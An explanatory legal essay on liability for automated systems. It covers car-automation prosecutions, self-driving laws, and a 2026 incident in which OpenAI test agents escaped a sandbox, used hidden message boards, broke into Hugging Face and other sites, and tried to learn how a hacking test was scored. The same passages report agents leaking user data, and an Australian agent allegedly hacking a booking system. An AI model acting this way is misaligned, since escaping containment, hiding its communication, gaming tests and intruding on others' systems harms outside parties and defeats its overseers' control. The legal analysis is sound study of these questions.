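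Los Angeles prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but didn't charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. The case is thought to be the first American felony prosecution of a driver using a widely available system of this kind.

The case against the driver was simpler than a case against Tesla would have been. Prosecutors could rely on ordinary driving law and argue that he should have seen the red light. To convict Tesla, they would have had to show that it was grossly careless in designing or selling Autopilot, and that this caused the deaths even though drivers were supposed to watch the road.

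### The Aschaffenburg case

In 2012 a driver had a stroke and lost consciousness near Aschaffenburg, in Bavaria. His car would probably have left the road before reaching the next town, but its lane-keeping system steered it back. The car continued into the town at high speed and killed a woman and her child.

The driver could not control the car after he lost consciousness, so he could be at fault only if he had known beforehand that he was unfit to drive. Prosecutors didn't charge anyone at the manufacturer, although ordinary negligence would have been enough.

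Eric Hilgendorf, a German professor of criminal law, applies the principle of permissible risk to the case. Lane-keeping systems prevent many accidents, so a manufacturer isn't negligent merely because one occasionally makes an accident worse, provided the company does what it reasonably can to reduce the danger. This seems right for an unexpected accident, but the defence weakens once the danger is known. A manufacturer that still sold cars that couldn't respond to an unconscious driver would have more trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable care.

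### Did the fault standards change the outcomes?

The fault standard helped prosecutors in the French cases by letting them charge Airbus and Air France without showing that anyone had lied or knowingly risked passengers' lives. But the outcome depended on causation, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same crash under the same law.

The car cases are even weaker evidence that American law protects companies by requiring intent. Prosecutors in Arizona and California charged the drivers with crimes that require only carelessness. Germany has a lower threshold for criminal carelessness than either state, yet prosecutors there didn't prosecute the manufacturer. Prosecutors' choices and the difficulty of proving a case against a company seem to have mattered at least as much as the fault standard.

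Another possible explanation is that the pilots of all four airliners died, so nobody could prosecute them, while Vasquez and Aziz Riad survived. Both had a clear duty to watch the road. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. This describes Vasquez better than Aziz Riad, because Uber designed the system, chose how to test it and gave her the tedious job of watching it alone.

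American prosecutors do pursue companies that make automated machines, but often for deceiving regulators. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi made by Cruise, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid trial. The offence was submitting the false report, and it didn't depend on whether Cruise had been careless.

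A fraud case can still bring a much larger penalty than a manslaughter conviction. Boeing's criminal penalty in 2021 was more than 900 times the fine Airbus received in Paris. But the French court held Airbus responsible for the deaths, which the American fraud charge did not do for Boeing.

These cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and the best-known ones are unlikely to be typical. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the law. Boeing's employees allegedly deceived a regulator, the Air France court had detailed flight recordings, and the Aschaffenburg driver was unconscious. None of the defendants had made a general-purpose AI model that millions of people could use.

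### New rules for self-driving cars

Some legislatures have tried to settle in advance who is responsible when a car drives itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines the *user-in-charge* as the person in a position to control a car that the government has authorised as self-driving. While the self-driving feature is on, this person generally can't be guilty of an offence arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving, but they are still responsible for other things, such as insurance. The government aims to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

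A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how the car drives. If the car drives badly, regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false or misleading safety information or withholds information they need, and the penalties are higher if this leads to a death or serious injury. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead drivers into thinking it can drive itself.

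Like the Boeing charge, the main British offence for companies involves deceiving a regulator. An honest but careless company would not commit it, although prosecutors could still consider corporate manslaughter if somebody died.

France went further in a 2021 ordinance. The driver isn't criminally responsible for how the car drives while an approved automated system is in control and being used as intended. If the car then kills or injures someone, the manufacturer can be guilty of the usual offences of careless killing or injury, but prosecutors must prove it was at fault. The driver's protection doesn't depend on prosecutors showing that the manufacturer misled anyone.

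These laws would not have protected Vasquez or Aziz Riad. Uber's car was a prototype, and Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that required the driver's constant attention, so neither would have qualified as an authorised self-driving car. The lane-keeping system in the Aschaffenburg case would not have qualified either.

Even in an authorised car, the user can become responsible again after the car asks them to take over, though Britain gives them a transition period first. If that period is too short for someone who has been reading or watching a film, the law could again punish a person for failing to do something few people could manage. Regulators can reduce this risk by testing how long ordinary drivers take to regain control, instead of relying on the manufacturer's estimate.

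In 2021, a law reform committee in Singapore considered a broader option: requiring designated companies to take reasonable measures to prevent their AI systems from causing harm, similar to the duty that workplace safety laws place on employers. This duty could apply to a medical chatbot as well as a car.

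## Was it a crime when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The break-in was probably not a crime, based on the evidence public so far. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers and took private data and passwords. A person who did the same could go to prison. But the main hacking laws of the United States, Britain, France and Germany punish only intentional intrusion, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended this one.

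### What the agents did

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI tested how well its newest models could hack by running them as *agents*, which work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. It gave them a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It relied on a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet.

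According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and found passwords that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, in a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests.

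On 16 July, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI connected it to its own agents, and it announced this the next day.

OpenAI had meant to keep most of the agents apart. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to the exercises, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Neither Hugging Face nor METR found that a person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face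 incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Other developers have also lost control of their agents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, because a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures, according to the research institute LawAI.

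### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Five of its offences might seem to fit the incident.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove about the conduct | Fault required for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | No damage required |
| Computer fraud | Knowing access without authorisation, with intent to defraud | No damage required |
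| Sending damaging code | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Intent |
| Reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| Causing damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None |

Prosecutors could easily prove several elements. The Act covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Hugging Face had not authorised anyone to run these commands on its servers, and finding a leaked password doesn't give permission to use it. The agents obtained private code and more passwords. Prosecutors could probably show damage too, because the Act defines it as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. The agents modified a private code repository, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines the agents had taken over.

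The difficulty is intent. It doesn't matter much that no human typed the commands, since people can commit crimes using software. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes a civil case in which Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser logged in to Amazon customers' accounts and shopped for them. A judge granted an injunction, finding that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims under the hacking laws even though an agent had done the browsing. The injunction was on hold during an appeal as of July 2026. But Perplexity built its browser to use sites like Amazon's and allegedly carried on after Amazon told it to stop, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents away from everyone else's computers.

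A prosecutor is unlikely to succeed by replying that OpenAI did intend its agents to hack, and they merely hacked the wrong computer. The exercises involved practice targets on OpenAI's own systems, where the company could authorise an attack, so intending those attacks is not the same as intending to break into someone else's computer without permission.

The fraud offence fits even less well. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, so if they were deceiving anyone, it was OpenAI.

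The agents left unusually good evidence of what a prosecutor would call intent in a human. In one log that OpenAI published, an agent reasoning about the attack wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in, but that the law currently treats an AI agent very differently. Matthew Tokson, who also commented on the Florida investigation, doubts that courts are ready to find intent in anything that isn't human. The logs can therefore help prove what happened, but they can't establish criminal intent.

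State law offers no easy way around this. California's computer crime statute, for example, generally requires the defendant to have acted knowingly.

### The Morris worm

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked on his blog why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Act. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

Robert Morris was a graduate student at Cornell University. In November 1988 he released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how weak network security was. He meant it to spread without disrupting anything, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself. The worm crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres around the country. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine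 of $10,050.

Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended the damage. A federal appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that "intentionally" in the statute applied to the access and not to the damage. Congress has since rewritten the damage offences, but the last two in the table still require intent for the access but not for the damage.

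Under the Morris decision, OpenAI couldn't escape conviction just because it was doing research, meant no harm or was surprised by how far its software went. But Morris clearly intended to gain access, because he wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, partly by guessing their passwords. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, entered Hugging Face's computers after escaping from an environment built to contain them.

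Part of the court's reasoning helps OpenAI. The court noted that in 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the rules on access because it didn't want to punish people who got into someone else's files by accident. A company whose software enters a computer against the company's wishes seems even less like the hackers Congress meant to punish.

### Is recklessness enough?

Some lawyers are more optimistic about a prosecution. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company could be guilty of causing reckless damage if it disables safeguards on a model that can hack and leaves it connected to outside networks. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case in which a car maker's remote software update allegedly damaged customers' cars. The judge found that the customers had adequately alleged intent.

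This argument gives too little weight to the offence's first element. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the passage of the statute that Cohen and colleagues quote requires the access to be intentional. Porsche meant to send its update to the cars, just as Morris meant his worm to enter other computers. Evidence that OpenAI ignored an obvious danger wouldn't prove that it intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

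Ryan Calo, another law professor quoted by eNCA, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is closer to the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge than to its definition of recklessness, which OpenAI could have met even if it thought an escape was fairly unlikely. Calo's description still fits the hacking statute better than the word "reckless" does, because recklessness about access isn't enough for any of the offences in the table.

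There is certainly some evidence of recklessness. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the intrusion:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were probing OpenAI's internal network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
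- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service that supplied software to the agents. They took it offline and spent two days on fixes.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. This resembles the hypothetical case of the three teams working on a medical chatbot, and American courts are reluctant to combine what different employees knew. Even if a court did, the evidence would show that OpenAI had reason to fear another escape, not that it wanted one. The fixes suggest that staff were trying to contain the agents, although a jury might think that two days of repairs were not enough.

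Prosecutors could also try to prove wilful blindness. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning about it. OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts, and although they may have done so badly, that isn't the same as deliberately avoiding the facts.

### Britain, France and Germany

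Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent doesn't have to concern a particular computer, so a hacker who attacks machines at random is guilty, but someone has to intend unauthorised access to something. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that nobody appears to have had that intent here, and that the Act may not cover companies that carelessly release a dangerous system.

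Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that "doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, which might cover setting an agent to work. But the defendant must also know that the act is unauthorised, so the firm thinks section 3 would not apply to someone who was unaware that the agent would act against another company's computer. A prosecutor would face the same obstacle under the American offence of reckless damage.

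Article 323-1 of the French Penal Code punishes anyone who "fraudulently" enters a computer system or remains in it. "Fraudulently" here means knowing that one has no right to be there, so carelessness is not enough. The basic offence carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €100,000. The maximum rises to five years and €150,000 if the intrusion deletes or changes data or disrupts the system, even if the hacker didn't intend that.

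The French offence of remaining in a system could matter in future cases. In 2015 France's highest court upheld the conviction of a blogger who had found a government agency's documents through a search engine. The lower court had acquitted him of entering the system unlawfully, because a security flaw had left it open. But he stayed and downloaded files after realising that the system was supposed to be private. By analogy, an AI company could be guilty if its staff discovered an agent inside someone else's servers and let it continue. OpenAI says it didn't find evidence that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after the intrusion ended.

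In Germany, anyone who gets around security measures to gain access to data not meant for them faces up to three years in prison under section 202a of the Criminal Code. German law too requires intent, but conditional intent is enough, so a prosecutor would only have to show that someone at OpenAI foresaw a break-in as possible and accepted it. This would be the easiest of the four countries' tests to meet. OpenAI could answer that its staff trusted the sandbox and the fixes, which would make them negligent at most. Prosecutors also need a complaint from the victim, unless they see a special public interest in the case.

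These laws are similar partly because of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that binds all four countries and dozens of others. Article 2 requires each member to criminalise access to a computer system without right "when committed intentionally". The treaty leaves the meaning of intention to national law, which is why Germany can include conditional intent. It also sets only a minimum, so a country could punish careless intrusion too. Still, a prosecutor in another member country would probably have no negligence offence to charge in the Hugging Face case.

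Article 12 of the treaty comes closest to dealing with carelessness. It requires members to hold a company liable when a manager's poor supervision makes it possible for a "natural person" (a human being) to commit a computer crime for the company's benefit. Poor supervision of AI agents therefore doesn't fit unless a human also committed an offence.

### What if it happens again?

Mishcon de Reya and Calo both point out that companies can no longer easily say that nobody could have predicted such an incident. This will matter most in civil cases, where a claimant may only need to show that the harm was foreseeable. In a criminal case, recklessness is easier to prove if the company knew that agents sometimes escape, but the hacking laws still require intentional access.

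Knowledge of a risk can come close to intent when the risk is high enough. Suppose a company runs 50,000 hacking agents with the same weak sandbox, and its own research suggests that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into a stranger's computer. It should expect five break-ins. If the agents act independently, the chance of at least one is more than 99%, so the company would be practically certain that its test would lead to a break-in that would be a crime if a human did it. Real agents may share what they discover, as OpenAI's did, so the true figure could be quite different.

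English law might treat that as intent. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew that. A German court would need to find only that the company accepted the break-ins, which would be hard to deny if it expected five and went ahead. American courts haven't decided how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to such a company. OpenAI would argue that Congress deliberately replaced "knowingly" with the stricter "intentionally" in 1986, while prosecutors would argue that access isn't accidental if the company knew in advance that it would happen.

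A company's response to the first incident would therefore matter. Alston & Bird expect that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions could help to prove intent or knowledge. Better precautions would make both harder to prove. OpenAI says it shut down the model mainly responsible for the attack, tightened its sandboxes and increased its monitoring. If its agents escaped again despite a serious effort to contain them, prosecutors might still prove negligence, but not much more.

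OpenAI has admitted to other incidents since July. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists agents that used a German wiki as a hidden message board, leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks.

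The Medicare incident happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became public after it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an agent researching medical spending broke into the portal on 19 June and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. The delay looks bad, but it doesn't show that anyone knew about the break-in when it happened, or when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July.

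### Investigations so far

No prosecutor appears to have announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by early December 2026. Federal investigations are often secret, so there may still be one. The FBI knew about the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The FBI declined to comment for Combs's July article, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026).

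The publicly known investigations have purposes other than prosecuting the break-in. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI, but MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state is looking for violations of consumer protection law. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on a Senate investigation led by Republican Josh Hawley. The Senate can demand documents and propose laws, but it can't prosecute anyone. California filed a civil suit against OpenAI in November.

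Australia has gone further in considering a prosecution. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry into the Medicare breach would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged. No charge appears to have followed so far. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that the accused intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. Because this is a federal crime, prosecutors could use the corporate culture rule to help prove the company's state of mind. But they would probably still need to link the access itself to an employee or another legal agent of the company, and an AI agent is not a legal agent.

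An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases involving AI agents, but it can't change what prosecutors must prove. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that his company wouldn't take legal action for now and called for the law to be updated. His decision doesn't bind federal prosecutors, who generally have five years to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in this case until July 2031.

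## What must a victim prove to win damages?

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI without proving that anyone intended the break-in, because most civil claims require only carelessness. A company in California owes damages for ordinary negligence, much as it would in Germany or England, and it can owe them for a death that no prosecutor would charge. The EU is about to make some claims easier than they are in the United States by letting people injured by defective software win damages without proving fault. But American victims can usually win more money, and they often pay their lawyers nothing if they lose.

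### Negligence in the United States

The widow of the patient who took methotrexate every day would have to prove four things against the chatbot's developer:

1. *Duty*: the developer owed the patient reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A Californian court would therefore probably start by assuming that a duty exists.
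2. *Breach*: the developer took less care than a reasonable company would.
3. *Causation*: the patient would probably have lived if the developer had taken proper care, and his death was a foreseeable kind of result.
4. *Damage*: she or her husband suffered a loss that the law compensates. American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for lost money alone.

Breach will often be the hardest element to prove. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose checking the chatbot's answers about every high-risk drug would cost $200,000 and remove a one in ten chance of a death that a jury would value at $10 million. The expected harm is $1 million, so skipping the check is careless. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they weigh the same things.

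Nobody has good figures like these for most AI precautions, and developers have not yet settled on standard precautions. Developers also can't rely entirely on matching their competitors' precautions to avoid liability. In 1932 Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for not carrying working radios, although few other tug owners supplied them.

A clerical slip in the test list could be enough for breach, and the widow wouldn't need to find a guilty senior manager.

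The widow may not have to explain why the model gave the wrong answer. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior argues that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The argument is less convincing for a chatbot, since even a carefully tested one occasionally gets a dose wrong. The widow would have a better case if she could show that the chatbot made the same error repeatedly.

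A jury could also divide the blame. If it found the developer 40% responsible and the clinic 60%, each would pay its own share of the damages for the widow's loss of companionship. But under California law, she could recover all her financial losses, such as her husband's lost earnings, from either of them.

### Is a chatbot a product?

American product liability law lets a victim recover damages from a manufacturer without proving negligence. The product must have been defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning.

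In practice, a claim about a product's design can look a lot like a negligence claim. Courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, whether its risks outweighed its benefits, or whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design. The widow might argue that the chatbot should have checked every dose against a pharmacist's database, without having to prove that anyone at the company had been careless.

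But these rules apply only to products, and courts have traditionally treated information differently. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software which does not work as designed might be one.

A chatbot's false statement about methotrexate resembles the false statement about mushrooms, while a missing dose check resembles a software fault. A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025, in a case over a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She allowed his mother's product claims to proceed only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals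 court reviewed the decision.

Developers also argue that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as free speech. OpenAI has raised this defence in a suit by the widow of a man killed at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. This defence gives victims another reason to focus on how a company designed and tested its chatbot.

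### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has prevented defendants from arguing in their defence that their AI acted on its own. The law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

An independent event can normally break the causal connection between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. An analysis for the California Legislature raised the concern that companies would describe their AI's decisions as such an event, and the statute bars this argument. No defendant is known to have won with it, and the Senate committee's only example of an attempt was the Air Canada case.

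The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the ban would keep out relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final statute allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Victims must still prove every part of their claim.

Axios describes an Australian incident in which a man asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If this had happened in California, AB 316 would have barred both the man and the agent's developer from arguing in their defence that the agent acted alone. Either could still have argued that nobody could have foreseen the hack. In a negligence case, that may be nearly the same defence, so AB 316 probably changes little except how lawyers present their arguments.

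### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf without proving everything that an individual victim must. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two theories:

- OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. California says the company promised secure sandboxes and constant monitoring but didn't follow its own policies.
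- OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, because it endangers any computer connected to the internet.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California wants penalties, a court order making OpenAI change its practices, and any profits the company made from the conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack.

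The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim, because California can compare OpenAI's promises with its records. Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out one against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. Lead paint was already in many California homes, whereas most of the danger the state describes here is from future attacks.

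Florida's suit of 1 June 2026, which also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is broader. Besides deception and public nuisance, the Florida Attorney General alleges negligence, gross negligence and strict liability for a defective product. He states that "ChatGPT is a product". Florida wants a jury trial, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, and punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to a state court in September.

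Florida will have trouble with causation, because it blames ChatGPT for harms as general as addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers. Eight more states sued in October, mainly under consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict self-improving AI until developers can show it is aligned with human values. Such suits can be expensive even if they never reach trial. Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

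### The EU's new product rules

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settled that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It covers AI systems but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

A victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts can consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

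A company that sells an AI system under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, even if another company built the model. The clinic could therefore be liable if it presented the chatbot as its own. If a developer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data not used for professional purposes. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, it doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses for a customer. It also wouldn't help Hugging Face, because only human beings can claim and OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

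Developers may also argue that the Directive excludes information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The chatbot's answer about methotrexate is a very similar mistake, but a court could treat it as a sign that the software itself was unsafe. This seems the better view, since the Directive would otherwise do little for people harmed by chatbots.

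### Evidence and presumptions

In much of continental Europe, victims have had few ways to obtain a company's internal documents. The Directive lets a victim who presents a plausible claim ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. American *discovery*, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses before trial, generally goes further.

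The Directive also requires courts to presume some facts unless the company disproves them.

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
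| The product was defective, and this kind of harm typically follows from such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption could help most in AI cases. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, which is a higher standard than the American "more likely than not". If a case is complex enough, the widow could win in Germany by showing that a defect was likely, unless the company disproved it.

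EU judges had already made it easier for victims to prove their claims. Mondaq describes a 2015 ruling that courts could treat a pacemaker as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017 the Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer that a vaccine had caused an illness even though scientists disagreed.

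A company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although some countries restrict this defence. The defence wouldn't help the chatbot's developer, because a simple test would have revealed the wrong dose. While companies control the software, they also remain responsible for defects they introduce through updates or leave in place by failing to provide safety updates.

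### When the new rules begin

The Directive applies to products that companies put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A chatbot released before then stays under the old rules unless the developer later modifies it substantially.

Each member state must pass its own law to put the Directive into effect, and Austria will be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Victims generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive, so Austrians may have to rely on an older law written for physical goods. They might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for the delay.

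The widow in Manchester couldn't use the Directive under English law, because Britain has left the EU. England still has strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software sold on its own. She would probably rely mainly on negligence, as she would in California.

### The EU law that never passed

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. If a victim proved that a company had broken a duty of care, the directive would have let courts presume that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

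National law therefore still governs claims outside the Product Liability Directive. In Germany, section 823 of the Civil Code covers intentional or negligent harm to life, health, property and similar rights, but generally not purely financial loss. The French Civil Code is broader and lets people claim for almost any kind of loss caused by someone else's fault. If a negligently run AI adviser lost the savings of someone who had no contract with its operator, the victim would probably have a better claim in France.

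Some European politicians want a renewed European approach to AI liability, including Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October the centrist parties that support the Commission's president were divided over the idea. Reviving the 2022 text would help less than its supporters might hope, because victims would still have to prove fault.

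### Should AI developers pay even when they are careful?

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compared OpenAI's agents with human employees, wants American courts to go further than the EU has. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI as an *abnormally dangerous activity*, as they already treat blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries out such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were.

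Weil's main argument is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. A company could take every precaution a court would recognise and still impose a serious risk on strangers. It would owe them nothing under negligence law if they were harmed, so it would have little financial reason to invent better precautions or delay a risky release.

He also wants larger damages for accidents that could have been catastrophes, because no company could pay for an actual catastrophe. Suppose an AI failure did $10 million of damage but had a one in a thousand chance of doing $100 billion. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $100 million, so the company would pay $110 million. Judges usually allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so this would require a significant change in the law.

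Critics can object that strict liability penalises careful developers, because a company that did everything right would pay as much for an accident as one that had ignored warnings. Supporters can reply that careful companies should have fewer accidents and so pay less overall, but this is true only if precautions prevent a lot of the harm. Where they don't, strict liability mostly discourages people from building the technology, which Weil would accept if the risks outweigh the benefits.

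Making developers pay for all the harm their models cause is also hard to justify when they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the medical chatbot saves a hundred lives for each death it causes. Its developer can't charge for most of that value, so strict liability might lead the developer to withdraw a useful product.

This objection is weaker for agents that escape during testing, because the companies attacked never chose to use them. In eNCA's article, Matthew Tokson says some people favour strict liability for such escapes, while others would first ask whether the developer could have prevented or foreseen them. Ryan Calo tells Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they consider AI socially useful. If he is right, American victims will mostly have to prove negligence or a defective product, unless legislators change the law.

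### How much can a victim win?

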